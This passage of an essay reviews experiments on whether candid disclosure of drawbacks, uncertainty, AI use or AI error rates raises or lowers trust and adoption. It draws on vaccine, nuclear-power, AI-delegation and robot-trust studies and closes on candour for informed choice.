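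In their second experiment, Kerr and colleagues asked 1,034 people about a new nuclear power plant. Readers rated the balanced text 4.92 for trustworthiness and the persuasive one 4.70, and they also thought better of the balanced text's author. Yet support for the plant was higher among those who read the persuasive text. The researchers hadn't measured support beforehand, so they couldn't tell whether the persuasive text had raised support or the balanced one had lowered it.

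In both experiments, the balanced text had its largest advantage among people who started out sceptical, who found it more trustworthy than the persuasive text and mentally argued against it less. People who already favoured vaccines or nuclear power saw little difference, though the roughly 14% who were keenest on vaccines found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy. Campaigners who tested their leaflets only on supporters could therefore miss the benefit of candour.

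Sceptics don't always prefer a candid message, however. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 763 vaccine-hesitant people chose which of several messages they found most trustworthy. About 28% picked the one that gave both benefits and harms as absolute risks, and 29% picked one that gave only the benefit, as a relative risk. A relative risk can make a benefit look large by leaving out how rare the illness was to begin with. These people may have been unable to notice what the second message left out.

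### When trust rises and acceptance falls

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest case of trust and uptake moving in opposite directions. Its experiments, with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, compared vague messages about a vaccine with transparent ones that disclosed either good or bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities.

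Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that openness about neutral or positive facts did raise support. An authority with good news therefore does better to state it precisely than to say that everything is fine.

Michael Bang Petersen argues that people who hesitate after reading about a real drawback of a vaccine have a reason that the authorities can still discuss with them. He also thinks the trust that openness earns will help in the next health crisis. That is plausible, but the experiments measured acceptance soon after people read a message, and an unvaccinated person can fall ill before the long-term benefit arrives.

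Overstating uncertainty is not candour, and it can lower both trust and uptake. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its text on vaccines and autism from saying there was no link to stressing that a link could not be ruled out. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes an experiment comparing the two versions among nearly 3,000 Americans. Those who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to have them and had less trust in the authority behind the information.

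### Admitting to using AI

Being honest about using AI seems to reduce trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI lost trust compared with people who did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that in these experiments students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Saying that a human had reviewed the work, or that AI had only proofread it, did not prevent the loss of trust.

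Schilke and Reimann think people see the use of AI in work such as grading essays as less legitimate. Students expect their professor to read their essays, so her admission that she used AI suggests to them that she took a shortcut. They lose trust in her, whatever they think of the software.

Publishing a chatbot's error rate differs from admitting "I used AI" in two ways. Customers already know that the product is AI, so the company isn't revealing a hidden shortcut. They can also act on the error rate, because a 2% rate and a 40% rate call for different behaviour, whereas "I used AI" gives them no such information. University of Virginia researchers found a similar problem with news. In two experiments with more than 4,000 people, labelling a story "AI-generated" cut trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false.

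One of Schilke's explanations, that people may reward openness less than they penalise what it reveals, could still apply to an AI company. A company with a high error rate would probably lose customers by publishing it, and those who left for a better product would be right to go. In the experiments, though, people who kept quiet about using AI were trusted even less if somebody else exposed them than if they disclosed it themselves.

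### Admitting an AI system's faults

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of disclosing how good AI products are. In it, 330 people made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could decide themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones were usually wrong. Participants earned money for each correct decision and learned straight away whether they had got it right.

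Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score for each system, although a third of the bad systems also had high scores. The scores did not reliably change how often people used AI, but they led people to choose bad systems less often. People who saw the scores got about 1.2 more decisions right in every ten when three of the ten systems were bad, and about 0.8 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, the scores made no reliable difference to results.

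A third version also disclosed the quality of each system's training data, which made the good systems easy to identify. The researchers tested it only where nine of the ten systems were bad. People who saw this information handed 58% of their decisions to AI, compared with about a third among those who saw only names or accuracy scores. Here, candour about the bad products increased the use of AI because people could safely choose a good one.

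Yet those people still made 42% of the decisions themselves instead of handing them to a system that was right nine times in ten. As a result, they got about five fewer decisions right out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that they were overconfident, wanted to keep control or still distrusted AI. This partly supports the case for raising trust, since accurate information alone did not persuade people to use a system that would have helped them.

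A single company deciding whether to admit its product's faults is in a different position, because it can't make its rivals do the same. Older experiments suggest that candour can help. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied an assistant that looks for meeting requests in emails. Preparing people for its imperfections made them more willing to accept it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), people who had used an AI agent were more likely to want to keep using it if researchers had introduced it as less competent, even though it performed at human level for everyone.

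That second result supports modesty more than honesty, because the modest descriptions undersold the agent. It also applies only to people who had tried the agent, and the researchers warn that a description can drive people away before they try it. A company that describes its agent modestly could therefore gain loyal users and still end up with fewer users overall.

Governments have similar reasons to hesitate. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which describing the benefits of AI for routine tasks raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, compared with describing purely human management. Messages that highlighted the tensions of delegating work to AI reduced trust below the level for human management. This suggests that a government can lose trust by raising such problems, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a department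 published one system's error rate along with its plan for correcting mistakes.

*Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) is more hopeful. It reports that people inside organisations who came to understand AI's limits also came to trust it more. But the study is qualitative, and those people were learning from their own successes and failures, so it can't show that an announcement about limits would have the same effect on the public.

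### Whether overclaiming leads to a collapse of trust

Advocates of candour often reply that trust won by overclaiming collapses when the product visibly fails. This is a reason to be candid only if people notice the failure and punish a speaker who overclaimed more than they would have punished a cautious one, and if the extra punishment outweighs what overclaiming gained.

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested whether a confident claim loses more trust than an uncertain one when it proves wrong. In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new COVID-19 vaccine. Half read a confident announcement that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate,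 and that there might be things nobody knew yet. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer to 40%.

Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, so the confident announcement had gained nothing. Afterwards, trust fell in both groups, but further in the group that had heard the confident announcement, leaving a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further in that group, although the gap afterwards could have been due to chance.

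The cautious announcement was wrong too, because 40% lies outside the range it gave. It seems to have protected the speaker by preparing people for the figure to change. But the two announcements differed in several ways, including how firmly they promised an end to restrictions, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered. The vaccine was also imaginary, and people read the bad news minutes after the announcement.

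Batteux and colleagues also describe mixed results from earlier research in other fields. After a terrorist attack, people found intelligence forecasters more credible and less blameworthy if they had expressed uncertainty. In geology, cautious and confident forecasters fared about the same after an unlikely event. In finance, people had less trust in forecasters who had hidden the uncertainty and turned out wrong, but did not pull out of the investment. Customers might likewise lose trust in a boastful AI company but keep their subscriptions.

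The best-known examples of overclaiming outside the laboratory are anecdotes. The 2019 review describes the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons, which left out or obscured warnings about the limits of the intelligence. After the invasion, investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction. The case shows how removing uncertainty can help a government win support for a decision it can't reverse. But there is no way to tell how much trust the government would have kept with a more candid dossier, because no such dossier was published for comparison.

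A visible failure also doesn't usually destroy trust in a machine. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust in a robot during construction tasks. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the robot delivered materials successfully, dropped to 57.0 when it failed, and recovered to 65.6 after an apology. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study of 38 people, trust recovered more fully when the robot explained itself.

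People can come to trust a system whose faults they know. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research in which logistics staff grew to trust an imperfect AI planning system more over time because they learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them. It also cites evidence that trust falls most after the first failure. If so, a warning might help most before that failure, but these studies did not compare people given an honest description of the system with people given an inflated one.

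Users can't see many of AI's failures, as with the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments who never learned the right answers. A chatbot company that overclaims about legal advice may therefore never face a collapse in trust.

Whether candour costs a company customers can depend on how many of them notice failures. In an invented example, an honest advertisement wins 400 customers and an exaggerated one wins 500. Of the customers who notice a serious failure, 20% leave if the company had warned them and 40% leave if it hadn't. If half of all customers notice a failure, the honest company keeps 360 and the other keeps 400. The honest company keeps more customers only if more than about 83% notice. Bad publicity would change this calculation by reaching people who had seen no failure themselves, and so would a regulator that fined companies for false claims.

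Nobody appears to have run an experiment that follows ordinary users for months after a company either discloses its AI product's error rate or exaggerates its accuracy. Such an experiment would settle the matter for AI. For now, controlled studies support the claim that overconfidence makes a later disappointment somewhat worse, but not the claim that it makes trust collapse.

### Candour for adoption and candour for informed choice

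Being precise about an AI system's faults deters adoption less often than most communicators assume. Numbers seem to reduce trust less than vague hedges do, and sceptics, whom an adoption campaign most needs to reach, may trust a balanced account more. As with the plant app, the system's error rate should appear next to the rate for people working without it. Candour is also more likely to help adoption if the same people will hear from the speaker again and will find out when the product fails.

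But candour won't always help the communicator. The persuasive text won more support for a nuclear plant, and honest information about a vaccine's drawbacks put some people off. A campaigner who needs one favourable vote, or a company whose product fails in ways that customers can't see, may gain by saying less. If the public needs to know about such faults, a regulator will have to require disclosure, because the company's own interest won't ensure it.

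If the goal is informed choice, whether lower uptake is a failure depends on who turned the product down and why. A tenant who stops asking a chatbot about eviction after learning that it gets 40% of such questions wrong may have chosen well. But a truthful leaflet that mentions rare errors may lead a patient to refuse an accurate cancer scan, and that may be a bad choice. Before printing the leaflet, the hospital could ask a few dozen patients how many errors they would expect in 1,000 scans, and how many from a doctor working alone.
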